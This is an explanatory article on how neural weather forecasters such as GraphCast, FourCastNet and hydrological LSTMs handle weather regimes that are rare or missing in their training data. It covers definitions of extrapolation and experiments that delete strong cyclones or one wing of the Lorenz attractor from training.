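# How neural weather forecasters perform in weather regimes that are rare in their training data

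## Rare weather regimes and what a neural forecaster learns from

For more than half a century, weather services have made forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on supercomputers. Since 2022, neural forecasters have spread alongside these physics-based models. A neural forecaster is a neural network trained on past weather to predict future weather without solving those equations. They do very well on average. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that neural forecasters now match or beat physics-based models on most headline scores, but that the evidence on extreme weather was much less clear-cut.

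A forecaster can do well on average but poorly in particular kinds of weather. A regime is a class of weather situations defined by a stated rule, such as rain between 0.1 and 0.2 mm per hour, or tropical cyclones of Category 5, the strongest on a five-step scale. Neural forecasters learn from examples, and their training data contain very few examples of some regimes.

### Training on past weather

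*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a global model from Google DeepMind with a typical design. The model takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 quantities, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for each of about a million grid points some 28 km apart at the equator. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as input and repeats the process. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

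Training adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters to make its predictions resemble what actually happened. The software squares the difference between predicted and archived values and averages the result. In simplified form, it minimizes

L = average over start dates, lead times and grid points i of Σ_j s_j w_j a_i (x̂_ij − x_ij)²

where x̂_ij is the predicted and x_ij the archived value of quantity j at point i. The factor a_i is the area of the grid cell, s_j brings quantities with different units onto one scale, and w_j is a weight that the developers choose for each quantity and height. No term refers to the kind of weather. Lam and colleagues averaged uniformly over time, so a quiet Tuesday counts as much as the day a hurricane makes landfall.

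GraphCast's results suggest that such weights matter. The weights w_j are smaller at lower air pressure, and the thin air at 50 hPa (roughly 20 km up) and above carries only 0.66% of the total. GraphCast did worst there against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. It was significantly better than HRES on 89.9% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and on 96.9% when Lam and colleagues excluded the 50 hPa level. The low weight may not be the whole explanation, but one would expect this pattern if training does little for cases that barely count in the average.

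### What the archives contain

Most global neural forecasters learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) explains that ERA5 blends the observations from a 12-hour window with a short forecast that starts from the previous reconstruction. The forecast fills the gaps between instruments, giving a complete picture of the atmosphere on a regular grid. Because a physics-based model produces that forecast, a neural forecaster trained on ERA5 learns partly from that model.

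ERA5 provides hourly data, but GraphCast was trained on only every sixth hour from 1979 to 2017, or about 57,000 global states. Adding data from 1959 to 1978 brought little benefit. The training set contains less independent information than its size suggests, because states six hours apart resemble each other and any one place has only 39 Augusts in the data.

A network trained on ERA5 also learns ERA5's errors, and later training on better data may not remove them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three neural ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones. Developers had fine-tuned the operational models on the initial conditions of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, but the distribution of cyclone intensities these models produced was still close to ERA5's.

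Radar archives are used for nowcasting, which means forecasting rain over the next minutes to hours. A radar measures how strongly rain reflects its pulses, and a standard formula converts that reflectivity into a rain rate. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) uses national radar maps of Germany with 1 km spacing, one every five minutes. *RainPro-8* (Pablos Sarabia, Nyborg and colleagues, 2025) uses European radar maps with 2 km spacing, one every ten minutes, from December 2023 to November 2024. These archives have much finer resolution than ERA5 but cover a much shorter period. One year of European radar yields more than a million training examples but contains only one summer of thunderstorms.

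### Equations, single forecasts and ensembles

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere and steps the equations of motion forward in time. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than its grid, such as individual storm clouds. More historical data does not directly improve such a model; experts have to improve its formulas and methods. Its equations still apply to a storm stronger than any on record. However, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DPSformer* that heavy rain is rare, which leaves few cases for tuning and checking the approximate formulas.

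GraphCast and HRES each issue a single forecast, while an ensemble is a set of forecasts that together represent the possible outcomes of the same situation. The difference matters for extremes because a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that this smooths out features such as sharp wind peaks. Developers train neural ensembles to reproduce the whole range of outcomes, so individual forecasts can stay sharp.

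Neural forecasts also run quickly, which makes large ensembles practical. GraphCast needs under a minute on one specialized chip to forecast ten days of weather, while HRES takes about an hour on a large computing cluster. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which runs up to 1,000 ensemble members where 50 are conventional. If an outcome has a 1 in 200 chance, an ensemble of 50 misses it entirely 78% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 contains it about five times on average, provided that the model gives the outcome the right probability. Extra members do not add training examples. WeatherNext Cyclones gets some of those from a global database of historical cyclones, which its developers added to the usual analyses. Zhang and colleagues expect neural ensembles trained on ERA5 to struggle with unprecedented weather much as single neural forecasts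 do, but this is the main dispute in the literature.

### How a regime becomes scarce

Category 5 cyclones are rare in nature, with five to seven worldwide in an average year, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). That rate implies 30 to 42 storms from 2018 to 2023, but ERA5 contains only 20 that meet the definition used in the paper, a central pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

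These storms make up an even smaller share of the training average. Pressure that low occurs somewhere in the tropics in about 5% of the ERA5 states from 1979 to 2015, and a disc with a radius of 200 km, roughly the inner part of a cyclone, covers only 0.025% of the Earth's surface. Multiplying the two shows that the cores of the strongest storms make up around one part in 80,000 of the data.

Other weather is missing because the archive is short. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record because its return period, the average time between occurrences, is long. If an event has a return period of 100 years at some place, the chance that it never happened there during the 39-year archive is 0.99 to the power 39, or 68%.

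Record heat is the standard example of a rare weather regime. Zhang and colleagues took the highest ERA5 temperature from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month, then looked for higher values in 2020. They found 162,751 heat records, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many. But heat records make up only 0.09% of the combinations of cell and time that they examined.

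Heat records outnumbered cold records five to one, which fits a warming climate. Messori and colleagues note that records now fall much more often than they would in a stable climate, so the training archive tends to reflect a cooler climate than the one the forecaster is used in. However, a temperature that is unprecedented in one town may be ordinary a few hundred kilometers to the south, and the archive includes both places.

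The remaining kind of scarcity comes from how developers select training data. Most radar images show little or no rain, but heavy rain causes the damage, so developers of nowcasting datasets often keep rainy sequences and discard most dry ones, based on how much rain later fell. Metzl and colleagues call such datasets wet-biased. Their examples include the training data of DGMR and NowcastNet, two influential nowcasting models, and SEVIR, a collection of storm events that many later studies have reused.

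Metzl and colleagues applied DGMR's selection method to the German archive and kept 425,713 of 6,221,943 candidate sequences, or 6.84%. An entirely dry sequence had a 0.4% chance of selection, which cut the share of such sequences by a factor of about 17. The chance rises with the amount and extent of rain, so the share of sequences with only a patch of drizzle also fell, but by less.

### Plentiful and scarce rain

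Most researchers start from the opposite imbalance. Huang and colleagues describe rainfall as a long-tailed distribution, with plentiful cases of no or light rain in the "head" and scarce cases of heavy rain in the "tail". They argue that training on such data biases networks toward weak rain. Their description is broadly right for data that has not been filtered by rainfall. Pablos Sarabia and colleagues published the share of data in each rainfall class for RainPro-8, their model for forecasting European rain up to eight hours ahead. They kept the dry cases and excluded from training only areas with less than half radar coverage. The table merges some of their narrower classes, and its last two columns are calculated from their figures.

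| Rain rate (mm/h) | Share of all training pixels | Share of pixels with radar data | Share of rainy pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 79.64% | 91.5% | – |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.44% | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 4.10% | 4.7% | 55.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 1.78% | 2.0% | 24.1% |
| 10 to 25 | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| 25 or more | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| no radar data | 12.97% | – | – |

Light rain is common only in comparison with heavier rain. The lightest rain class has 72 times as many pixels as the heaviest, but there are about 55 times as many dry pixels as pixels with 0.1 to 0.2 mm/h. The phrase "no or light rain" therefore combines two groups of very different sizes.

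Pixel counts can also overstate how much a network can learn about heavy rain. The training set has trillions of pixels, so even the heaviest class has several hundred million. But these all come from one year's storms, and the same storm appears repeatedly because successive training examples overlap in time. The number of separate storms is probably a better guide.

Sequences that stay dry or nearly dry are the most common kind in continuous use, but they are scarce in a wet-biased dataset. Light rain still appears in such a dataset because heavy showers usually have a fringe of it, but light rain on its own becomes less common. A claim that light rain is common or rare therefore needs to specify the dataset and the unit of counting.

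### What an average hides

Suppose a regime makes up 1% of cases, and a model's squared error is 9 there and 1 everywhere else. The overall squared error is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08.

The typical error in the regime is three times as large as elsewhere (the square root of 9), yet the overall mean squared error is only 8% higher than that of a model with an error of 1 throughout. The model that does worse in the regime could make up the difference by cutting its squared error in common weather from 1 to about 0.92. If the regime's share were 0.02%, like that of the heaviest rain in the table, the overall mean squared error would be 1.0016. Sun and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they left strong cyclones out of the training data and global scores barely changed.

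A regime's weight in the average depends on the size of its errors as well as its share of cases. A model that forecasts no rain where 25 mm/h falls makes a squared error of 625, and at a share of 0.02% this adds 0.125 to the average. The same mistake where 0.15 mm/h falls makes a squared error of 0.0225, and at a share of 1.44% this adds about 0.0003. Heavy rain contributes almost 400 times as much as drizzle despite covering far fewer pixels, so training on squared error in mm/h does very little to improve drizzle forecasts. Developers can change the balance by training on reflectivity, which has a logarithmic scale, as Metzl and colleagues did, or on rain classes, as Pablos Sarabia and colleagues did.

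The RainPro-8 comparison shows that a low average error can hide a failure to forecast rain. Of the seven models that Pablos Sarabia and colleagues tested, SimVP and Earthformer, both trained on squared error, had the lowest squared errors, at 1.34 and 1.36, against 1.50 for RainPro-8. But they forecast rain less than a fifth as often as it fell. Their frequency bias, the number of times a model forecasts an event divided by the number of times it occurs, was 0.19 and 0.16.

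Both networks used only radar as input, but that does not fully explain the result, because a radar-only version of RainPro-8 scored about twice as high as either on the critical success index, which counts correct forecasts of rain as a share of all cases in which rain was forecast or fell. The radar-only version had a worse squared error, 1.74, and a frequency bias of 1.35, so it forecast rain somewhat too often. For rain of 10 mm/h or more, Earthformer's frequency bias was 0.027, or one forecast for every 37 occurrences.

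## What separates interpolation from extrapolation

Interpolation means forecasting cases that the training data cover, and extrapolation means forecasting cases that they do not. A network can learn something about a regime from a handful of examples, but if it has none, it must extrapolate. Researchers use "cover" in at least four senses, and the same weather can lie inside the training data in one sense and outside them in another.

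The heat in London on 19 July 2022 is a good test case for a global model such as GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. The United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time that month.

### Four definitions and one hot day

By the simplest definition, a forecast is extrapolation if one variable at one place goes beyond its range in the training data. London stayed below 40 °C throughout the training years, so forecasting 40 °C there was extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues used this definition for their heat, cold and wind records. It is easy to check, and such records matter to the people affected, but it is a poor guide to what a global network can do, because the network also learned from other places.

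Another definition uses the range of the variable anywhere on Earth. The Sahara passes 40 °C every summer, so by this definition the London forecast was interpolation. A network may be able to use what it learned from hot places to forecast unprecedented heat in cooler ones, which researchers call translocation. Translocation might also help with record rain, such as Dubai's in April 2024. But a familiar value can occur in an unfamiliar situation. Mid-latitude storms, for example, can have very low central pressures without working like tropical cyclones. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere also need not break any record.

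Statisticians usually consider all the inputs together. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines extrapolation as inference outside the "support" of the inputs, roughly the set of input combinations that the process behind the data can produce. Temperatures of 30 °C and deep snow cover both occur in ERA5, but a case with both at the same place and time would lie outside the support. Under this definition, the London forecast was interpolation if the climate of 1979 to 2017 could have produced such a day, however rarely.

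Buriticá and Engelke (2024) argue in *Progression* that environmental scientists should compare new cases with the training sample, not with everything the process could have produced. A network learns only from the days in its archive. By this standard, a day hotter than any in the archive requires extrapolation, even if the climate of that period could have produced it. If the archive were ten times as long, its hottest day would probably be hotter, and extrapolation would start at a higher temperature. Climate warming adds a further difficulty because it changes the process itself.

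The last definition uses the convex hull of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For a single variable, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest value. For two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 variables, practically every new case falls outside the hull.

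GraphCast takes two weather states as input, which together contain about 450 million numbers, so each input is a point in a space with about 450 million dimensions. The convex hull of its roughly 57,000 training examples is the set of all their weighted averages, and it lies in a flat slice of that space with fewer than 57,000 dimensions. A new input will almost certainly fall outside the slice, and therefore outside the hull, whether it comes from an ordinary day or a record heatwave.

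| What the training data must cover | 40 °C in London, July 2022 | A mild, cloudy day in London |
|---|---|---|
| Range of temperature in London | extrapolation | interpolation |
| Range of temperature anywhere | interpolation | interpolation |
| Joint distribution of the whole input | unclear; depends on whether the old climate could produce it and how close a match must be | interpolation |
| Convex hull of the whole input | extrapolation | extrapolation |

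### The dispute over the convex hull

The hull definition puts every forecast in the same class, so it cannot explain why a model does well on some days and badly on others. Balestriero and colleagues similarly argue that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform, because image classifiers work very well on new pictures that lie outside the hull of their training pictures.

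The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its surface. The outer 5% of a ball's radius contains 14% of its volume in three dimensions and 99.4% in 100 dimensions. New points therefore tend to land near the edge, beyond the points already collected. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the hull definition and noted that, under it, high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test cases come from the same distribution.

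Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the convex hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if it is below. The theorem holds only in this limit, but taken at face value it implies that 57,000 points are enough for only about 42 dimensions.

Test data can fall outside the hull even when it is described by a network's learned features, which are far fewer than its raw inputs. Balestriero and colleagues tested this using 512 features that a trained network computes from photographs. With a million training pictures, 90% of test pictures fell inside the hull for 10 randomly chosen features, 26% for 20 and 1% for 30.

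Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that even these features overstate the number of dimensions. He trained classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the activity of their last 128 hidden neurons. Eight dimensions, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve classification accuracy. In this compressed space, most test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

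Compressing data can give a misleading picture of it. Balestriero and colleagues found that common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions hide the fact that no corner of a high-dimensional cube lies in the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression passed a stricter check, since the classifier still worked when it received the compressed version. But his networks were small, and there is no good reason to assume that eight numbers can describe the atmosphere.

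He also found that a test picture's distance from the training pictures was a better guide to whether the network classified it correctly than its being inside the hull. This finding is more useful for weather and suggests a workable definition, in which a forecast is interpolation if the training data cover the features that matter for it and extrapolation otherwise. Researchers rarely know exactly which features those are, so anyone who claims that a model extrapolates has to specify how the case lies outside the data.

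### What networks predict beyond their data

Many networks consist of layers that compute weighted sums and pass each sum z through the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. With one input and one hidden layer, such a network computes

f(x) = c + Σ_k a_k max(0, w_k x + b_k).

Each term is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping straight line on the other, so their sum is a series of connected straight segments. After the last kink, the function continues in a straight line.

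The last kink in a ReLU network's output could in principle lie far outside the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions usually become almost straight lines outside the training range anyway. They trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, with R² always above 0.99. They also proved that an idealized, infinitely wide two-layer network approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In experiments, the pattern held for networks of different depths and widths.

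Suppose that such a network learns y = x² from examples with x between 0 and 1. Within this range it can fit the curve as closely as one likes. The slope of the curve at x = 1 is 2, so a network that continues with this slope predicts

f(x) = 1 + 2(x − 1).

At x = 2 it predicts 3, while the true value is 4. If its last segment covers x from 0.9 to 1, its slope is the average over that stretch, 1.9, and it predicts 2.9. With a slope of 2, the gap between the straight line and the curve is (x − 1)², which is 0.01 at x = 1.1, 1 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 3. Slight extrapolation therefore causes little error, but the error grows quickly further out.

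The amount of water vapor that air can hold rises by about 7% per degree Celsius, so it curves upward with temperature. If a network extended this curve as a straight line beyond the hottest air in its training data, its estimate would be about 0.2% too low after one degree and 5% too low after five. A model could forecast many events that narrowly break records before this error became noticeable.

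Linear continuation suits a linear relation, but Xu and colleagues found that their networks extrapolated linear functions well only when the training points surrounded the origin. The errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or never changed. An archive in which two conditions always occur together has the same defect, because a network cannot learn from it which condition has the effect.

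Other networks extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well if their activation function, such as ReLU, resembles the function to be learned. For example, a network with a quadratic activation function could continue a quadratic curve if it had two layers, but not if it had four. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) presents evidence that predictions often drift toward a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. Under squared error, that prediction is the average of the training outcomes, which is one third in the example of y = x². Such a network would approach 0.33 at x = 2, much further from the true value of 4 than the straight line's prediction.

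In other cases extrapolation gives largely arbitrary results. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the readings. They varied the number of layers from three to nine and trained each version ten times from different random starting points. The networks' predictions agreed closely within the training range but differed widely beyond it, especially when the networks had more layers. All the networks had fitted the training data, so the data alone gave no basis for choosing between them.

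Global weather models are more complicated than any of these networks, and no theorem shows which behavior they follow. But the experiments show that a good fit to the archive does not determine how a network will behave beyond it.

### Networks with a ceiling

Some networks cannot output more than a certain value, however extreme their input. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found such a limit in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which hydrologists use to predict streamflow from rainfall and other weather. An LSTM processes a sequence day by day and keeps a memory, using gates to control what the memory takes in and discards.

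Each hidden value h_i that an LSTM passes to its final layer lies between −1 and 1, because the network applies a function that flattens out at those values. If the final layer computes a weighted sum, the output satisfies

output = b + Σ_i w_i h_i ≤ b + Σ_i |w_i|.

Training sets the weights w_i and the constant b, which determine the ceiling on the model's output. Baste and colleagues trained five LSTMs with 64 hidden values each on 196 Swiss river basins. The average ceiling was 73 mm of runoff per day, but the largest flood in the training data reached 183 mm per day.

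In practice the networks' output levelled off even earlier. Baste and colleagues replaced observed heavy rain with the amounts that engineers use to design infrastructure, which can exceed anything on record. The highest output was 60 mm per day, in response to 304 mm of rain in one day, and 1,000 mm per day for several days did not raise it further. In the three basins with the strongest response, rainfall increased by 39% between a 50-year and a 300-year event, but predicted runoff increased by only 6%. The prediction of a hybrid model, which combines an LSTM with a conventional hydrological model, increased by 51%.

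The flattening of the hidden values explains only part of this. For most one-day events, the gates kept the extra rain from entering the memory or discarded most of what the memory already held. Enlarging the network to 256 hidden values raised the ceiling to 120 mm per day and the highest actual output to 75. Adding 531 American basins to the training data raised them to 194 and 110, still far below the largest American flood in that data, 299 mm per day.

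The LSTM networks that Baste and colleagues tested failed on outcomes inside their training range. Runoff exceeded the networks' prediction ceiling on 66 training days, and training used each of those days 20 times. But those days made up only about 0.01% of the data, so missing them added little to the average error. Baste and colleagues therefore suspect the training method more than the LSTM design, though changing the loss function reduced the problem without eliminating it.

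The 73 mm figure does not apply to GraphCast and similar models, because they are not LSTMs. But the arithmetic applies to any network whose output is a weighted sum of bounded values. A simple test for a ceiling is to feed the model increasingly extreme inputs and see whether its output stops rising.

### Muted peaks and the conditional mean

So far the discussion has mostly concerned extreme inputs. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) treats these separately from extreme outcomes, which can follow from ordinary inputs. A forecast for noon on 19 July that starts 84 hours earlier begins with the weather of 16 July, before the heat peaks. GraphCast would need 14 six-hour steps to get there, so an extreme outcome at one step becomes an extreme input to the next.

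Outcomes further ahead are also uncertain, and this affects what a network learns. Suppose that, given the weather on 16 July, London has a 20% chance of 40 °C on 19 July and an 80% chance of 34 °C. A forecast of 40 °C has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 36 = 28.8, and a forecast of 34 °C has 0.2 × 36 = 7.2. The best choice is the average, 35.2 °C, with an expected squared error of 5.76. For any outcome Y and forecast f,

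E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)².

The forecast f cannot change the variance of the outcome Y, so the expected squared error is smallest when f equals the average outcome E[Y]. The target of every network trained on squared error is therefore the conditional mean, which is the average of all outcomes possible given the input.

If London has a 20% chance of reaching 40 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 34 °C, a network that predicts the exact mean will forecast 35.2 °C. That forecast is 4.8 °C too low if the temperature reaches 40 °C and 1.2 °C too high otherwise, so the errors cancel on average. Underestimating a peak is therefore not in itself a sign of failed extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that even a perfect conditional mean is too low on average when evaluated only on cases that turned out extreme.

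Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, give the real London forecast as an example. At 84 hours ahead, the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was lower than the single HRES forecast. HRES was also higher than the ensemble average in more than 80% of the 2022 heat records they examined. The ensemble's average underestimates extremes even though the ensemble solves physical equations and has no training range. Wessel and colleagues conclude that comparing HRES with a network trained on squared error confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

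Averaging over possible outcomes lowers a forecast peak only to the extent that the outcome is uncertain. If almost every possible outcome breaks the record, so does their average. At very short lead times the possible outcomes lie close together, so a large shortfall there needs another explanation, such as a poor estimate of the initial state or a real failure to extrapolate. Averaging also cannot explain why an LSTM predicts the same runoff as rainfall keeps increasing, because the average runoff should increase too.

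Training with squared error teaches a network the conditional mean only where there are training data. In a regime it has never seen, the network may predict neither an extreme outcome nor the correct average. A single forecast that is too low could therefore be either the correct average or an extrapolation error. Ensembles help to distinguish the two, because one can check whether they give the extreme outcome a reasonable probability.

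### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

Engelke and colleagues state that without data from a region there is no information about it, so any statistical guarantee there requires further assumptions. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual assumptions into three groups. The first is that one formula, such as a straight line, holds everywhere. The second is that the unknown function keeps some property beyond the data, such as continuing to rise or staying smooth. The third is that a known mechanism applies, such as a physical law, as physics-based weather models assume.

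Pfister and Bühlmann's method assumes that a function's rate of change is no more extreme outside the data than inside, which gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single prediction. For y = x² on the range from 0 to 1, the slope lies between 0 and 2, so at x = 2 the value should lie between 1 and 3. The true value, 4, is outside these bounds because the slope keeps growing. With the same data, applying the assumption instead to how fast the slope changes makes both bounds exactly 4, since that rate is 2 everywhere.

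Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, uses the uncertainty itself. Most regression models add noise to the outcome, Y = g(X) + η. Engression assumes that the noise enters earlier:

Y = g(X + η).

Suppose again that g(x) = x² and the training data stop at X = 1. If the noise added to X reaches 0.3, some training outcomes will be as high as 1.3² = 1.69, so the data contain information about g beyond the edge. The model has to learn the whole distribution of outcomes to use this information, because the average mixes these values with the rest. The function g also has to keep rising or keep falling. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, under these conditions, more noise lets the method extrapolate further, while least squares and quantile regression still fail.

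Forecasting with neural ensembles loosely resembles engression. Part of the uncertainty in a weather forecast comes from errors in the estimated initial state, which pass through the nonlinear motion of the atmosphere much as η passes through g. Neural ensembles also learn whole distributions, and two of them, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, train on a score closely related to engression's. These similarities may be one reason to expect neural ensembles to extrapolate better than networks that predict only an average. But engression's central proofs cover a single input variable and a function that only rises or only falls, a much simpler case than the atmosphere.

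Buriticá and Engelke use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They transform the input and the outcome to a common scale, then assume that, near the edge of the data, the median outcome approaches a simple formula dominated by a linear term, however complicated the relation is elsewhere. This assumption holds for a broad class of models and lets them bound the relative error some way beyond the training range.

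A related formula covers extreme outcomes. Above a high threshold u, the distribution of many variables approaches a shape with just two parameters, a scale σ and a shape γ. If a share p of days exceeds u, then the level that a smaller share q exceeds is approximately

u + (σ/γ) × ((p/q)^γ − 1).

If 1% of summer days at some place exceed 35 °C, with σ = 2 °C and γ = −0.2, then one summer day in 10,000 exceeds about 41 °C. A negative γ implies an upper limit, which here is 45 °C. The method uses moderately hot days to estimate the probability of days hotter than any observed, but a small error in γ matters more the further the estimate extends beyond the observations.

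Developers of neural forecasters seldom state their assumptions about weather outside the range of the training data, but a network's activation functions, output layer and loss always build some in. The archive cannot confirm these assumptions beyond the range it covers. Researchers can, however, narrow the training range by leaving out part of the archive, then test the model's forecasts on that part.

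## Experiments that remove a regime from training

Removing a regime from the training data lets researchers test extrapolation without waiting for unprecedented weather. They define the regime by a fixed rule, delete every training example that meets it, and train a new network. The new network must start from random values because an existing one has already learned from the deleted examples. Researchers then test it on cases from the missing regime and compare it with a network trained on the full archive.

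Deletion also shrinks the training set, which could worsen forecasts by itself. A careful experiment therefore includes a control network, trained with the same number of examples removed but with the regime kept. If the control does as well as the network trained on everything, and the network without the regime does badly, the missing regime is the likely cause. Wessel and colleagues point out that such experiments can show how much forecasts of extremes rely on similar events in the training data. The experiments do not measure how good a model is in normal use, when its training data include those events.

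### Half of a butterfly

Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, ran an early experiment of this kind on a toy system. Edward Lorenz introduced the system in 1963 as a drastic simplification of atmospheric motion. It has only three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the three variables of the Lorenz system never settle down or repeat. Plotted in three dimensions, they trace a butterfly shape called the attractor, circling in one wing for a while before crossing to the other. The same equations hold in both wings, so a network that learned them from one wing could also forecast the other.

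Scher and Messori trained a small ReLU network to predict the state of the Lorenz system 0.01 time units ahead. When trained on a million steps covering both wings of the system's butterfly-shaped attractor, the network had an average error typically below 0.03, with each variable scaled to a standard deviation of one. A network trained on only one wing did about as well in that wing, but its error in the other was around 0.7, so large that its forecasts bore little relation to the real system. Forecasts that started in the missing wing moved straight back to the training wing within a few steps.

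Forecasts suffered less when a smaller region was removed from the training data. When Scher and Messori removed only the tip of one wing, errors there were still about ten times as large as elsewhere, but the forecasts were reasonable. Long runs of the network also entered the missing tip on their own. They did not determine how large a gap in the training data a network can handle.

They also looked for the cause inside a network trained on the whole butterfly. Some hidden neurons had almost constant output throughout one wing. Fixing 20 of these neurons per layer at their average values barely changed forecasts in that wing but ruined them in parts of the other. The network had apparently learned separate rules for the two wings, which would explain why training on one wing helps so little in the other. Nearly all of the 20 network designs they tried behaved similarly.

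Scher and Messori got the opposite result with a different toy system, Lorenz-95, which has 40 variables arranged in a circle, like weather at 40 points along a line of latitude. They again deleted part of the range of possible states from the training data, but this time the errors in the deleted part were indistinguishable from those elsewhere. They found this somewhat counterintuitive, since Lorenz-95 looks more complex than the previous system. One plausible explanation is that each variable's change depends only on itself and three close neighbors, and the network they used also works on small neighborhoods. A combination of 40 values may therefore be new even though each short stretch of it resembles ones in the training data.

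Scher and Messori caution that removing a wing is harsher than missing a few rare extremes, and compare it to removing winter from a weather archive.

### Training FourCastNet without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with real weather, using FourCastNet, a global neural forecaster from 2022 that predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps. They chose it because it was publicly available for training and needed much less compute to train than later models such as GraphCast.

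The air pressure at the center of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. For each ERA5 state from 1979 to 2015, Sun and colleagues found the lowest sea-level pressure between 30°S and 30°N. They deleted every state where this pressure was below 988 hPa. They also deleted the two states before each of these, because the last phase of training uses forecasts two steps ahead. This removed a quarter of the archive. The median Category 3 storm has a pressure of 987 hPa in ERA5, so the cut roughly corresponds to removing Categories 3 to 5.

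Altogether they prepared five training sets:

| Version | Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | strengthen, but somewhat too little |
| Rand | as many states as noTC, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones | about the same as Full |
| noTC | states with a strong cyclone anywhere in the tropics | stall or weaken |
| noWP | states with a strong cyclone in the western Pacific | strengthen, usually less than with Full |
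| noNA | states with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | strengthen, but less than with Full |

Rand, the control, has the same size and seasonal mix as noTC but keeps every strong cyclone. It is therefore smaller than Full, and a third of its states contain strong cyclones, compared with a quarter in Full. Neither difference seems to matter much, since the models trained on Rand and Full forecast about equally well.

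Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting weights, because networks that fit the same data equally well can behave differently outside it. The 25 training runs each took about a week on four GPUs, for a total of roughly 700 GPU-days, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

The test cases were the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that count as Category 5 in ERA5. The Supporting Information for Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) lists 13 in the western Pacific, four in the North Atlantic and three elsewhere. One of those three was not a real storm and came from an error in ECMWF's physics-based model. For each storm, Sun and colleagues made forecasts from 51 slightly different initial states, starting either a day before the storm's pressure reached 988 hPa or a day after. They trained each version five times, so there are 5,100 forecasts for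 each version and starting time, but these cover only 20 storms.

### Forecasts that drift back to familiar weather

Hurricane Lee in September 2023 illustrates the result. Its winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to a SIAM News article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. In the Full and Rand forecasts, the rapid strengthening came about a day late, but the pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of them. In every noTC forecast, Lee weakened from the start and then slowly strengthened, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days.

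The other storms followed the same pattern. When noTC started a day before the threshold, it had some skill on the first day, but its predicted strengthening slowed sharply once the real storm reached 988 hPa. When it started a day after, with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted weakening. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable. noTC's tendency to stay near the intensities in its training data resembles the Lorenz network's return to the wing it was trained on, although noTC went slightly beyond its training range, with storms deepening to around 980 hPa.

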